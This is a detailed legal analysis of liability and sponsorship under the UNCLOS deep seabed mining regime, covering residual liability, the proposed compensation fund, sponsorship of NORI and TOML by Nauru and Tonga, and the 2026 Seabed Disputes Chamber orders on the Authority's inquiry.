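Residual liability would have made even a diligent state cover the missing $440 million. The Chamber recorded that some states argued for residual liability and others against it, but did not name them (paragraph 203). IUCN argued for it in detail. Donald Anton, one of IUCN's lawyers, later wrote a journal article titled *The Principle of Residual Liability in the Seabed Disputes Chamber*.

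IUCN started from fairness, arguing that those who profit most from mining the common heritage of mankind should not be able to leave everyone else with the cost of the damage. If the state was diligent and the company is insolvent, the seabed still needs repair.

As a legal basis, IUCN cited principles on hazardous activities that the International Law Commission adopted in 2006. Under these principles, the operator is liable first. If the operator's money is not enough, the state where the activity takes place "should also ensure" that victims can draw on further funds (Principle 4(5)). IUCN argued that the Chamber could take account of this principle because article 304 of UNCLOS allows for the development of new rules on liability.

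IUCN also proposed basing residual liability on the treaty's requirement that states take "all necessary and appropriate measures", rather than on customary law. On this reading, a state that had arranged no back-up source of compensation would not have met the requirement and so could not claim the exemption.

The Chamber refused, for two reasons, to make a state that had met its own duties pay for damage the contractor left uncovered. First, the treaty makes the state and the contractor each liable for its own failures, which "leaves no room for residual liability" (paragraph 204). Second, customary law did not impose this liability either, because the International Law Commission's work had not yet produced rules that made states liable for lawful acts (paragraph 209).

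The Chamber's refusal to impose residual liability is hard to fault on the law as it stood. Residual liability would have defeated the exemption almost as completely as strict liability, since a diligent state would still have had to pay whenever its contractor could not. Anton accepts that the Chamber could not find a customary rule. There was little state practice, and the Commission had issued its text as principles intended to help develop the law. Principle 4(5) also uses "should", and a state might satisfy it by requiring insurance or an industry fund without paying anything itself.

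The argument from fairness still applies as a criticism of the treaty, which states can change. Under the nuclear liability conventions, the state where the installation stands provides public funds as a second layer of compensation after the operator's. The Chamber left room for similar developments in seabed mining, noting that the law of liability is not static (paragraph 211).

The gap is also somewhat wider than the Chamber described. The Chamber identified a gap when the state was diligent but the contractor cannot pay in full, and when the state was negligent but its failure did not cause the damage. Anton adds a third case (last row of the table), in which neither the contractor nor the state has done anything wrong. UNCLOS makes contractors liable only for "wrongful acts", so the whole loss from an accident may go uncompensated if no rule was broken.

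### Requiring security in advance

Anton argues that due diligence already obliges every sponsoring state to make its contractor provide financial security before mining starts. This security, such as a bond or insurance, would cover damage nobody else would pay for. He considers it unreasonable for a state to know that such damage could go uncompensated and do nothing when it could easily act. The Cook Islands' 2009 seabed minerals law already required such security. If every sponsoring state had to require it, companies could not avoid the cost by choosing a more lenient state.

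The duty Anton describes goes further than the Chamber did, since it said only that national laws may deal with a contractor's financial viability. Even if Anton is right about the duty, the causation rule makes it hard to enforce through a claim for damages. In the $500 million example, a state that demanded no bond would have helped leave the victims uncompensated, but it would not have caused the discharge. A court that applied the Chamber's test strictly could therefore find the state in breach and still award no damages.

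Financial security also cannot make up for some kinds of damage, however large the sum. In February 2015 New Zealand's environmental regulator refused to let Chatham Rock Phosphate mine the country's continental shelf, although the company had offered to set up a trust fund in advance. The mining would have destroyed communities of animals that depend on stony coral, and the regulator found that neither the fund nor the company's management plan could ensure their survival.

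### The trust fund and the draft regulations

The Chamber rejected residual liability but suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund to cover damage that would otherwise go uncompensated (paragraphs 205 and 209). Article 235(3) of UNCLOS already mentions compulsory insurance and compensation funds as possible ways to ensure compensation.

The Authority has still not created the fund, which it has tied to its unfinished regulations on commercial mining. *Optimization of the environmental compensation fund system for the area* (Wang, Wang and Pan, 2025) traces the proposal through successive drafts. The 2016 and 2017 drafts did not mention it. The 2018 draft included an environmental liability trust fund, which became the Environmental Compensation Fund in 2019.

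The 2025 negotiating text now describes the fund as a "last resort", to keep it from replacing the liability of contractors and states. The Council would have to adopt the fund's detailed rules before it approved the first mining contract, though that timing is still disputed. The fund would cover harm that the approved mining plan did not foresee, or that arose from a breach of the conditions of approval. An earlier proposal would have covered only "unlawful" harm. Wang and colleagues welcome the removal of that word, because it could have excluded the losses the fund is meant to cover. If the new wording is kept, the fund could pay for an unforeseen accident in which nobody was at fault, but not for damage that the Authority had expected and accepted.

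It is much less clear where the money would come from. The draft lists payments by contractors before they start work, annual levies, penalties, contributions from sponsoring states and donations, but does not fix how much contractors must pay. Delegates once discussed a levy of 1 per cent but did not agree on it; some thought it too low and objected to a fixed percentage. Wang and colleagues doubt that voluntary payments would be reliable, and note that more than 30 member states were behind with their ordinary contributions to the Authority in August 2025. Oil companies finance the international fund for tanker spills in proportion to the oil they receive, but the first seabed miner would have few others to share the cost with, so an early accident could easily exhaust the fund.

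States have also not settled who may claim from the fund. Wang and colleagues recommend ranking claimants in a fixed order and using the fund only for harm that nobody else can remedy.

Bonds and insurance raise similar disagreements. According to Anton, the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission noted in 2015 that mining companies preferred insurance to bonds, and that it still had to work out how the two would fit together. In the International Seabed Authority's current draft, *Draft regulations on exploitation of Mineral resources in the Area* (June 2026), Regulation 26 concerns a financial guarantee from the contractor. It still has three alternative titles, which refer to environmental performance, to decommissioning and emergency response, and to closure.

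A group of delegations submitted a new proposal on the compensation fund in December 2025, and the secretariat drew on it for the next draft. But the International Seabed Authority's *Briefing note on the Further Revised Consolidated Text* (2026) says that the text is not binding and that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". Liability and environmental compensation were still unresolved when the Council finished its March 2026 meeting, according to JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026). Working groups submitted 16 sets of revisions before the July meeting, but none dealt with the fund.

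## Does the opinion prevent sponsorship by states of convenience?

The opinion makes sponsorship by states of convenience less attractive but does not prevent it. A company chooses such a state because it expects lighter rules or weaker supervision there. The Chamber held that all sponsors have the same general duties, so no state may offer its contractor a lower standard. But it did not tell the Authority how to recognise a sponsor of convenience or what to do about one. A company may also have other reasons to prefer a small, poor state.

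### Equal duties for rich and poor states

Much of UNCLOS favours developing countries, and the Chamber considered whether they also have lighter duties as sponsors (paragraphs 151–163). Article 148 promotes their participation in the Area, but only "as specifically provided for" in the treaty's seabed part. The Chamber read this to mean that a developing state gets special treatment only where a specific provision grants it (paragraph 156).

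Several provisions favour developing states. These states have preferential access to reserved areas. Other states must promote the transfer of technology to them and offer training to their staff, and the Council must take their needs into account in the rules for sharing the benefits of mining. The general provisions on sponsors' duties and liability contain no such preference, so they apply equally to all sponsors (paragraph 158).

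The Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea then gave a practical reason for this result. In paragraph 159, it described companies from developed states setting up subsidiaries in developing ones "in the hope of being subjected to less burdensome regulations and controls". It warned that if such sponsors "of convenience" spread, states would no longer apply the highest environmental standards uniformly.

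Equal duties remove one reason to look for a lenient sponsor. They also expose a lenient state to liability, which should make it more careful. But a company deals with its sponsor's actual laws and inspectors, and two states with identical duties can differ greatly in how well they perform them. The threat of liability is also weaker for a state that could never pay a large award.

### The exception for precaution

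The Chamber accepted that rules on direct obligations could treat developed and developing sponsors differently (paragraph 160), and it found one such difference, in the duty to apply precaution. The Authority's regulations refer to Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, under which states apply precaution "according to their capabilities", so the requirements may be stricter for developed sponsors than for developing ones (paragraph 161). The obligation to follow best environmental practices has no such qualification.

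However, a state cannot rely on the label "developing" alone. The Chamber looked to the scientific knowledge and technical capability available to each state in the relevant field (paragraph 162), so a developing country with a strong oceanographic institute might have to do more than others with similar incomes.

"Available" knowledge could also include expertise that a state can hire. The *Nauru Seabed Minerals Authority Regulations 2025* allow the national regulator to commission an expert review of a sponsorship application. A state with that power and the money to use it would struggle to defend a poor decision by saying that it employs no marine scientists.

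The exception leaves a small opening for sponsorship of convenience, since a company might hope that a less capable state would require less precaution. How small is unclear, because the Chamber also treated precaution as part of due diligence, which is the same for all states, and did not explain which rule applies where the two overlap.

### Access to reserved areas

UNCLOS itself gives mining companies the most obvious reason to choose a developing state as their sponsor. The only companies that may apply for a reserved area are those that a developing state sponsors and effectively controls (Annex III, article 9(4)).

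In the University of Hamburg doctoral thesis *Environmental Obligations and Liability of Private Contractors*, Leite Neves da Luz (2024) examined whether the seabed regime encourages sponsorship of convenience. Private companies were carrying out nine of the Authority's 31 exploration contracts, seven directly and two through partnerships with state-owned companies. Six of the nine were in reserved areas.

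Equal duties have no effect on this incentive. The Chamber wanted states to put the reserved-area rules into practice so that developing countries could take part in mining "on an equal footing" with developed ones (paragraph 163). It added that developing countries should receive the necessary assistance, including training. But a country without capital or ships can rarely use a reserved area alone, so the rules meant to help it also give foreign companies a reason to seek its sponsorship.

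### Who owns the Nauru and Tonga contractors?

Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML), whose applications led to the opinion, both hold contracts in reserved areas. According to Greenpeace International's *Inquiry on Potential Breaches by ISA Contractors* (2026), earlier explorers in Germany, Russia, Japan, South Korea, France and elsewhere provided the sites and data about them.

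Both contractors began under the mining company Nautilus. When the Authority considered TOML's application in 2011, Nautilus still owned all of TOML's shares. NORI told the Authority that it no longer had ties to Nautilus or anyone else outside Nauru. But as Leite Neves da Luz points out, a former chief executive of Nautilus sat on NORI's board and signed its contract. The same person had founded another mining company, DeepGreen.

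DeepGreen became NORI's owner and bought TOML in 2020, after Nautilus went bankrupt. It later listed on Nasdaq as The Metals Company, which is registered in Canada. It owns both contractors outright, as well as the American subsidiary through which it now seeks US mining permits. Its chief executive, Gerard Barron, also runs the American subsidiary and is a director of both contractors.

Greenpeace International argues that the subsidiaries operate as a single business under their parent's direction. The parent's filings confirm that it owns them, but the International Seabed Authority's public entry for the contractor, *Tonga Offshore Mining Limited*, lists Tonga as the only sponsor.

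### What the sponsors receive

Both states revised their sponsorship agreements in 2025. *TMC the metals Co Inc. Commitments Disclosure*, a note to The Metals Company's accounts for that year, gives the main financial terms.

| | Nauru and NORI | Tonga and TOML |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration contract began | July 2011 | January 2012 |
| Current sponsorship agreement | 29 May 2025 | 4 August 2025 |
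| Payment per tonne of nodules recovered | $2, adjusted for inflation | $2, adjusted for inflation |
| Annual fee for administration and oversight | Initially capped at $500,000 | $90,000, rising by up to 5 per cent a year |

The per-tonne payments apply only to nodules that the companies recover under a contract with the Authority. The agreements also provide for "continuity" payments, which Greenpeace International describes as compensation payable if the United States authorises the group to mine instead.

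Nauru has a further interest in the company's success. The Metals Company's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, includes a warrant that lets Nauru buy 9,146,268 of the parent's shares at $4.72 each until May 2030. These shares equal about 2.5 per cent of those outstanding in April 2025, and buying them all would cost Nauru about $43 million in cash. Nauru can use the warrant only after certain conditions relating to US permits and commercial mining are met. The state that supervises NORI would therefore gain from a rise in the parent company's share price and from mining under US permits, outside the UNCLOS system.

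Sponsorship costs the company much more than the annual fees. The Northern Miner's *TMC pushes US seafloor mining hub as loss widens* reports a one-off $38 million charge in 2025 for the revised agreements.

The fees give some idea of what each state can spend on supervision. Tonga's $90,000 might pay for a few officials, but not for regular independent monitoring of ships far out in the Pacific. Nauru's larger fee is still modest for that task. In both cases the contractor pays for its own supervision. Many regulators charge the companies they oversee, but a state with little other money for the work depends more on the company's cooperation.

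The payments are also small compared with a sponsor's possible liability. If Nauru's negligence left it owing the $440 million in the earlier example, it would need payments on 220 million tonnes of nodules to cover the debt. The parent has guaranteed some of NORI's financial obligations and promised Nauru limited indemnity, but The Northern Miner reports that the parent ended 2025 with only $117.6 million in cash.

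Critics in Tonga have raised the same problem. Exploration can cause damage before commercial mining begins and Tonga starts receiving payments per tonne. The headline of the Tonga Independent's *Seabed Mining Deal Could Leave Tonga Liable Before Earning a Dollar* slightly overstates the problem, since Tonga does receive the annual fee. Islands Business' *Tonga signs with mining company* adds that Tonga signed its 2021 agreement with little public consultation, and that civil society groups, youth advocates and legal experts repeatedly expressed concern before the 2025 revision.

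### How the Nauru agreement affects supervision

Nauru's agreement gives it real powers over NORI. Nauru's officials, or experts working for Nauru, may board ships, examine records and check whether the company is causing pollution or breaking the Authority's rules (clause 14). NORI must also report on its activities every year.

Other clauses could make Nauru reluctant to use these powers or tighten its rules:

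- Nauru may pass new laws that its duties as a sponsor require, but it must consult NORI first. If a law materially increases NORI's financial obligations, the two sides must negotiate changes to Nauru's payments that keep the company's overall burden the same (clauses 10.2 and 10.3).
- If the agreement conflicts with Nauruan law, the agreement generally takes precedence (clause 10.1(b)). Nauru's seabed minerals legislation prevails only as it stood when the parties signed. The new sponsorship regulations followed 24 days later.
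- Nauru must promptly give NORI a copy of any important correspondence it receives from the Authority about the company (clause 12). This could include a warning about a suspected breach.
- NORI may transfer its rights to another company in the group without consulting Nauru, which must help with the transfer. If another country then sponsors the new holder, the agreement with Nauru ends and future payments stop (clause 11).

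If due diligence came to require stricter measures, adopting them might reduce Nauru's payments or lead its contractor, NORI, to find another sponsor. Nauru could not use its agreement with NORI as an excuse before the Chamber, because a contract with a company does not reduce a state's duties under a treaty. It might therefore have to choose between breaking the agreement and failing in its duties to other states.

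### Must Canada sponsor the companies too?

UNCLOS requires a second sponsor when another state or its nationals effectively control a company, which might address sponsorship by states of convenience. But the treaty does not define effective control, and the term has two competing interpretations.

Under the regulatory interpretation, a state controls a company if the company is incorporated there and subject to its laws, so sponsorship by Nauru and Tonga would be enough. Under the economic interpretation, control depends on who owns the company, finances it and chooses its directors, so NORI and TOML would probably need Canada's sponsorship as well.

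The Authority has followed the regulatory interpretation. Its Legal and Technical Commission knew that Nautilus owned all of TOML's shares, but accepted that Tonga had effective control because Tonga's sponsorship certificate was "in due and proper form". Leite Neves da Luz quotes the secretariat's 2014 analysis, under which the parent's home state need not sponsor a subsidiary as long as the two companies remain formally separate.

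In paragraph 77 the Chamber restated the rule on second sponsors but didn't define control, so the thesis goes too far when it also maintains that the Chamber confirmed this interpretation. If anything, the paragraph supports the economic interpretation, because it treats nationality and effective control as different connections. If incorporation were enough to establish control, the requirement for a second sponsor would have almost no purpose.

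Under the economic interpretation, Canada would have to exercise due diligence over NORI and TOML, but according to Leite Neves da Luz it had no legislation on sponsorship. The companies would also lose access to their sites, because only companies under the effective control of a developing state may apply for reserved areas. This could end their projects even if Canada were willing to sponsor them.

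Good practical arguments support the Authority's approach. No state has to sponsor a company, so a rule requiring Canada's consent would let Canada block a project that Nauru wanted. The nationality of a parent company's investors can also be hard to establish, since shares like The Metals Company's trade on Nasdaq and may change hands every day. A test based on incorporation and a signed certificate is at least easy to apply.

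Even so, the economic interpretation fits the treaty's wording better. But the regulatory one is well established in practice, and the states on the Council approved both contracts in 2011, so a court might hesitate to overturn it. Klaas Willaert, a legal scholar whom Leite Neves da Luz cites, proposes a more limited reform. Companies would have to disclose their partnerships with developing states, and the Authority might set standards for how they share the proceeds. This would help the Authority see who benefits from a contract, even without requiring a second sponsor.

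### The comparison with shipping

The Chamber's phrase "of convenience" comes from shipping. Shipowners often register vessels in countries they may have no other connection to, such as Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and the Bahamas. Registration there can be easier, with lower taxes and looser safety standards. International law requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but states have never clearly defined this link, and they cannot refuse to recognise a ship's nationality simply because it is missing.

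Leite Neves da Luz fears that effective control will become a similarly empty requirement. The clause that lets NORI's rights move to a company with a different sponsor strengthens the comparison with shipping, because shipowners can also change flags if a country becomes too strict.

But a seabed contractor has less freedom than a shipowner. It needs a contract with the Authority as well as a sponsor, and it must follow the Authority's rules wherever it is incorporated. Reserved areas also give it a reason unrelated to lenient regulation to choose a developing state. Shipowners have no equivalent reason, and neither would AI developers.

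### Are the small states' laws more lenient?

Leite Neves da Luz compared the laws of states that sponsor private companies and found that those of Nauru and Tonga were often stricter than those of richer sponsors. Both gave officials extensive powers to inspect contractors and demand information, and both required a security deposit and insurance. The United Kingdom and Singapore did not require regular reports, and Singapore's law contained no inspection powers. The small states were more lenient in one respect: they could end a sponsorship only for serious, persistent or wilful breaches.

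The states' liability rules also varied. The thesis concludes that Nauru, Tonga, Kiribati, the Cook Islands and Belgium made contractors strictly liable for environmental damage, while the United Kingdom and Singapore did not clearly do so. This conclusion may be wrong for some of the Pacific states, because their laws refer to "wrongful" acts or omissions, and strict liability does not normally require wrongdoing.

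These findings make it hard to argue that Nauru and Tonga attract companies by offering weaker rules. But the findings do not show that the companies wanted strict sponsors, because Tonga passed its law in 2014 and Nauru in 2015, several years after NORI and TOML had found their sponsors. Comparing legislation also cannot show how often officials inspect ships or whether they would penalise a company that their government depends on for money.

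The thesis cautiously concludes that international environmental obligations set minimum standards and do not themselves permit sponsorship of convenience. But the system tends to encourage such sponsorship, because states can choose different rules on contractors' liability and the Authority asks so little about who controls a company. Leite Neves da Luz recommends a stricter test of control and strict liability for contractors in every sponsoring state. The stricter test is better supported, because there is little evidence that companies choose sponsors by their liability rules.

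### The case for sponsors such as Nauru

Edwin Egede, a legal scholar whose argument Leite Neves da Luz discusses, defends what he calls the "Nauru/Tonga Model" because, without private companies, a right to share in the common heritage of mankind would have had little practical value to Nauru. He notes that the Chamber objected to companies seeking lighter regulation, not to foreign subsidiaries as such.

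The phrase "of convenience" can also imply that a company has simply used a small state, even if the state's government decided for itself that the income and training were worth the risk. Scoop quotes Nauru's president, David Adeang, describing The Metals Company as a "trusted and respectful" partner and the arrangement as a possible model for other developing states. The comments come from the company's own press release, so they show that Nauru's government publicly defends the deal but are not independent evidence that it is a good one.

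Critics also tend to apply the phrase "state of convenience" selectively. The American defence company Lockheed Martin could not get sponsorship from the United States, which is outside UNCLOS, so it explored the Area through a British subsidiary. The United Kingdom had a weaker reporting law than Nauru, yet few people would call it a state of convenience. Singapore could sponsor a company in a reserved area, even though it was among the richest countries per person, because the Authority has never defined which states are "developing".

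This defence is a convincing argument against judging sponsors by their size or wealth, but a less convincing defence of every agreement they sign. A government may freely accept terms that make its contractor harder to supervise, but other countries with an interest in the seabed did not agree to those terms. Greenpeace International objects that the two states would benefit from mining under US permits while the rest of humanity, for whom the Authority holds the minerals, would not.

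In the Cook Islands, the state-owned Cook Islands Investment Corporation holds the exploration contract itself and relies on a Belgian company, Global Sea Mineral Resources, for money and technical skills. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission regarded this as genuine cooperation, but it questioned whether a similar partnership between a state-owned company in Kiribati and The Metals Company met the requirement of effective control. State ownership gives a government more say over the contract but also more responsibility. Leite Neves da Luz notes that the Cook Islands must answer for the contract's performance and for any damage its Belgian partner causes.

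## How has the sponsorship regime worked since 2011?

The Chamber has never held a sponsoring state liable for damage. It received its first contentious case in June 2026, when the contractors sponsored by Nauru and Tonga sued the Authority. Commercial mining has not begun, so the liability rules remain untested. The hardest test of the regime has come from the group that owns both contractors, which is asking the United States, a country outside the treaty, for permission to mine.

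### National laws and their limits

At least nine states have passed seabed mining laws: Belgium, the Cook Islands, the Czech Republic, Germany, Kiribati, Nauru, Singapore, Tonga and the United Kingdom. Most of these laws let officials inspect contractors and demand information, and the stricter ones also require a deposit and insurance. The opinion probably had its clearest effect in Nauru, which had planned to rely on a private contract but passed a law in 2015.

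*Are UNCLOS States Parties Ready to Meet their Obligation to Ensure*, a post on the blog of the Norwegian university UiT, finds that most of the 172 parties have not begun to put the duty to ensure compliance into national law. It cites work by Lily and Robb, who found a few laws that expressly ban unauthorised exploration or mining and make violations a crime. Most parties sponsor nobody, so the missing laws mattered little while companies worked in the Area only under contract with the Authority, but they matter more now that companies are applying for American licences.

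Exploration tests only part of the regime. Over a 15-year contract, observers can check whether a sponsor has legislated and whether it inspects its contractor. But exploration disturbs much less of the seabed than mining would, and nobody has yet had to litigate causation, the cost of restoration or a contractor's insolvency. The lack of liability awards is therefore poor evidence that sponsors supervise well.

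Contractors' own reports are not much better as evidence. Early in 2026 the Authority asked all 21 of its contractors about possible breaches, and all of them replied that nothing had put them at risk of non-compliance. NORI and TOML were among them, although a sister company had already applied to mine under US law.

### The American route

The United States has its own statute, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which Congress passed in 1980 as an interim measure, partly to encourage states to conclude a treaty. On 24 April 2025 the White House revived it with Executive Order 14285, which directed the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to "expedite" its review of exploration licences and commercial recovery permits for areas beyond national jurisdiction (Völkerrechtsblog, *A New Liability Frontier*, 2025).

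Five days later, The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for a commercial recovery permit. Nearly 40 states supported a statement by the Authority's Secretary-General that all activity in the Area must take place under the Authority's control. Antsygina notes in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted* that the areas in the American applications overlap substantially with those in NORI's and TOML's contracts. The group was therefore asking the United States, which is not a party to the treaty, for permission to mine sites it already held under those contracts.

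Other companies followed. A NOAA official reported more than ten applications by late January 2026. Five applications for exploration licences have become public, two from The Metals Company's subsidiary and three from other American companies.

NOAA later certified an exploration application from The Metals Company's subsidiary, a step towards a licence. On 30 September 2026 two conservation groups sued NOAA over the certification. The agency had released none of the relevant material for public review, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). On 9 November the company said it expected a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Mathlouthi's claim in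 October that the United States had already begun to license commercial recovery was therefore premature.

### The Authority's inquiry

The Authority has no power over the US government, but it can question its own contractors. On 21 July 2025 the Council told the Secretary-General to obtain information from contractors at risk of breaking their contracts. It asked the Legal and Technical Commission to pay specific attention to breaches that might arise from "direct or indirect actions", including breaches of the obligation to respect the multilateral system. The Council named no company, but Bloomberg Law's *Seabed Regulators to Question Mining Firms Seeking US Licenses* (2025) called the decision an oblique reference to The Metals Company.

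The Chamber later set out what happened next in its Order on NORI's request, ITLOS's *Case concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026). When the Secretary-General wrote to all contractors in January 2026, NORI replied that the inquiry was unlawful because UNCLOS did not give the Secretary-General a supervisory role. The Commission then picked out two contractors for further questions. A letter of 16 March asked NORI:

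- whether it had done or planned anything, directly or indirectly, that might help someone appropriate part of the Area or its minerals outside UNCLOS
- whether it had done or planned anything inconsistent with its own exclusive rights
- whether any of this involved sharing exploration data with anyone outside its contract

Three days later the Council asked the Commission to ensure due process at every stage and to give contractors and their sponsors a right to respond.

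NORI did not answer the questions. On 21 April it asked what procedure the Commission was following and on what legal basis. The Commission's chair replied in May that the members were not in session and that she could not take a position for them. The 31 May deadline remained in place. NORI filed its case on 5 June, and TOML filed a parallel one.

NORI and the Authority disagreed about which procedure applied. In 2024 the Commission had adopted criteria for identifying contractors that responded inadequately to its concerns. It acknowledged then that it had no express legal basis for publicly naming such contractors if they had not broken their obligations. It also said it was elementary that contractors should know in advance what penalties they might face. NORI claimed the same safeguards. The Authority replied that the inquiry was a separate procedure at an early stage, and that the Authority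 had decided nothing and had only sent a private letter asking for information. It had also offered consultations for the end of June, which the companies declined.

### What the Orders of 18 July 2026 require

The Chamber first had to decide whether it could hear the case. Article 189 of UNCLOS bars it from reviewing how the Authority exercises its discretion, and the Authority argued that choosing whom to question fell within that discretion. The Chamber held that observing due process is "extraneous to the exercise by the Authority of its discretionary powers" (paragraph 132). It could therefore examine the procedure without judging whether NORI had complied with its contract. This ruling on jurisdiction is provisional, but Antsygina thinks the Chamber is unlikely to reverse it.

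All eleven judges then agreed on these measures, which apply until the final decision (paragraph 216):

- The Authority must act in accordance with the relevant legal framework, including rules of due process, both in the inquiry and in handling NORI's application to extend its contract.
- The Authority must clarify the inquiry's procedures and its questions, or give NORI the relevant information, so that NORI can respond meaningfully and within a reasonable time. The Chamber expects NORI to engage constructively.
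- Both sides must cooperate and refrain from anything that might aggravate the dispute.

NORI and the Authority each had to report on compliance by 31 August 2026. The Order for TOML, ITLOS (2026), contains the same measures, but only for the inquiry, because TOML had no extension application before the Authority.

The Chamber refused the companies' broader requests to suspend the inquiry and to stop the Authority from adopting, publishing or relying on any findings. It also refused NORI's request for a ban on any step against its extension that drew on the inquiry. The Authority had asked that the companies pay its costs, and the Chamber refused that too.

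The Metals Company (2026) welcomed the Orders as important for the rule of law. The International Seabed Authority replied in its *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* that they did not prejudge the merits and that it would continue to carry out its mandate. The Chamber found that the Authority's assurances were too general, that NORI's request for clarification had gone unanswered, and that the company could lose its chance to be heard before a final judgment (paragraphs 196–197). It did not find that the Authority had broken any rule.

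Louisa Casson of Greenpeace called the litigation a "distraction tactic" to draw attention from the American applications. Antsygina accepts that it serves the company's strategy and takes up the Authority's time, but doubts that a purely tactical case would have won a unanimous ruling. A year after the Council ordered the inquiry, the Commission still had no substantive answers to its three questions, and this delay was certainly useful to the company.

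### The extension of NORI's contract

NORI's contract was due to expire on 22 July 2026, four days after the Order. The company had applied in January for a five-year extension. It feared that the Commission, which handles both extensions and compliance, would hold NORI's failure to answer against it. An earlier report by the Authority's Secretary-General had described an "inherent conflict of interest" when the same body approves and enforces contracts.

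For about a week, the litigation put the extension at risk. On 29 June the Chamber's president called on both sides to avoid anything that might frustrate the Chamber's eventual orders. The Authority responded by advising the Commission to stop considering the extension, and NORI then asked the Chamber to confirm that the Commission could continue. By the time the Commission decided on 7 July to proceed, the Authority had formally undertaken to process the application fairly and keep it separate from the inquiry.

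The Council approved the five-year extension shortly after the Order. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that the Authority also put off the mining regulations at its July session. The inquiry had produced no finding against NORI, so the Council had no established breach to justify a refusal. NORI can still lose its contract, but only for serious, persistent and wilful violations of its fundamental obligations. TOML's contract expires on 11 January 2027, so the Authority must soon decide whether to extend it too.

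### Can the Authority treat the group as one company?

The inquiry raises the question of whether NORI and TOML are responsible for their American sister company's actions. Writers on EJIL: Talk! have discussed forcing contractors to choose between the Authority and the United States. They have also discussed an "economic unity" theory, which treats companies under common ownership and direction as a single enterprise and is relevant to the Authority's power to refuse extensions.

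The main argument for the theory is that a corporate group could otherwise easily use the formal separation between its companies to evade the treaty. One subsidiary could keep exclusive rights under the treaty while another mined the same site with a foreign permit. The 2026 Order gives this argument some support. The Chamber stressed that a contractor has no independent title to the minerals and that its rights are inseparable from the treaty system (paragraph 63). Judge Kittichaisaree added in a declaration that the Chamber might consider at the merits stage whether the companies' conduct was "a misuse of the doctrine of separate legal personality".

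Company law, however, ordinarily treats a subsidiary as a separate legal person from its parent. Antsygina points out that sister companies are even more separate, since they are formally linked only through their parent. NORI signed a contract with the Authority, but its American sister company did not.

The Authority accepted Nauru and Tonga as the only sponsors because it treated their contractors as formally separate from the Canadian parent. If it now treats the group as one company in order to discipline it, it will be harder to explain why Canada need not sponsor the contractors, or why they may hold reserved areas.

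The Authority may not need the disputed theory of corporate groups. A contractor must ensure that its employees, subcontractors and agents obey the applicable law when they work under its contract, and NORI could be in breach through its own conduct. UiT lists both NORI and TOML as having contracts with an American applicant. If either passed on exploration data that it was not free to share, the Authority could act on that without treating the companies as one legal entity. The question about data is therefore the most useful of the three, because its answer depends on evidence rather than on that theory.

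A rule that made contractors choose would be simpler, but the Authority would need a legal basis for it. The Authority can terminate existing contracts only for serious violations. It has more freedom when a contract comes up for extension, and the Chamber said that it would not substitute its own judgment for the Authority's on extensions (paragraph 131). But the Authority had undertaken to keep NORI's extension separate from the inquiry, so it could make little use of that freedom in July 2026.

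### What must other states do?

Nauru and Tonga have the clearest duties because they signed sponsorship certificates. The Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore suggests they may have to show that they exercised due diligence, including by preventing their contractors from circumventing the rules. At a minimum, a diligent sponsor would itself ask its contractor the Commission's three questions. Nauru's agreement with NORI already lets Nauruan officials examine the company's records.

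Nauru instead supported NORI before the Chamber, and Nauru's vice-president, Lionel Aingimea, spoke at the hearing. UNCLOS gives a sponsoring state the right to take part in such a case, and Nauru said it was defending fair procedure, not asking the judges to decide whether NORI had complied. That position is compatible with due diligence. But Nauru also has a duty to assist the Authority, and it stands to gain financially if the group mines under American permits. The Chamber pointed out that sponsors and contractors must cooperate with the Authority, and the Authority with them (paragraph 207).

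Other parties to UNCLOS may have duties too. Article 139(1) refers to activities by a state's nationals and by anyone the state or its nationals effectively control. Unlike the liability rule in article 139(2), it does not mention sponsorship. UiT argues that every party must therefore use due diligence to stop such people from taking part in mining under an American licence. On this view, the duty could extend to Canada as the home of the parent company, to states whose nationals supply equipment or services, and to the ships' flag states.

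The strength of that argument depends on the connection:

| State | Connection with the American applications | How strong is the case for a duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Bahamas, Cook Islands, New Zealand | An applicant has named ships flying their flags as suitable for exploration | Strong if the ships do the work |
| Netherlands, Switzerland | Allseas has a contract with an applicant | Strong if it operates mining equipment, weaker for other services |
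| Canada | Home of The Metals Company, which owns an applicant | Disputed, because the applicant is an American company |
| A state whose port receives the minerals | Landing or processing | Weak under article 139 |

Ports have the weakest connection because the Chamber's 2011 definition of "activities in the Area" excludes carrying minerals to land and processing them there. A port state might still have obligations under article 137, which bars parties from recognising rights to minerals acquired outside the treaty. It would have to consider whether letting a company land and sell the nodules amounted to recognition.

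Canada's case depends on how far a state must regulate conduct beyond its borders. UiT argues that states may need laws with effects abroad, since a parent company could otherwise use a foreign subsidiary to do what it may not do at home. Antsygina doubts that the drafters meant to impose such a duty. But Canada could restrict what the parent does in Canada without regulating the American subsidiary directly. For example, it could prohibit the parent from financing or directing unauthorised mining.

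Eastwood, Chung and Samsonova disagree with UiT in *UNCLOS Articles 137 and 139*, arguing that neither article imposes a blanket prohibition on mining outside the UNCLOS system. The first author, Nathan Eastwood, shares a name with the lawyer who represented NORI before the Chamber.

UiT's reading fits the text of article 139 better, at least for nationals who do the mining themselves. The article requires activities in the Area to conform to the seabed part of the treaty, and that part requires a company to have the Authority's approval. It is much less clear that the duty covers insurers, banks and consultants. Even where the duty applies, it requires only due diligence.

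### What does the United States owe?

The United States is not bound by UNCLOS and did not sponsor anyone under it, but customary law still applies. Mathlouthi argues that the country must prevent pollution, exercise due diligence and assess environmental impacts before mining, partly because its own practice supports those rules. On this argument, leaving the treaty system "concentrates" responsibility on the state that issues the licence, because no international authority shares the supervision.

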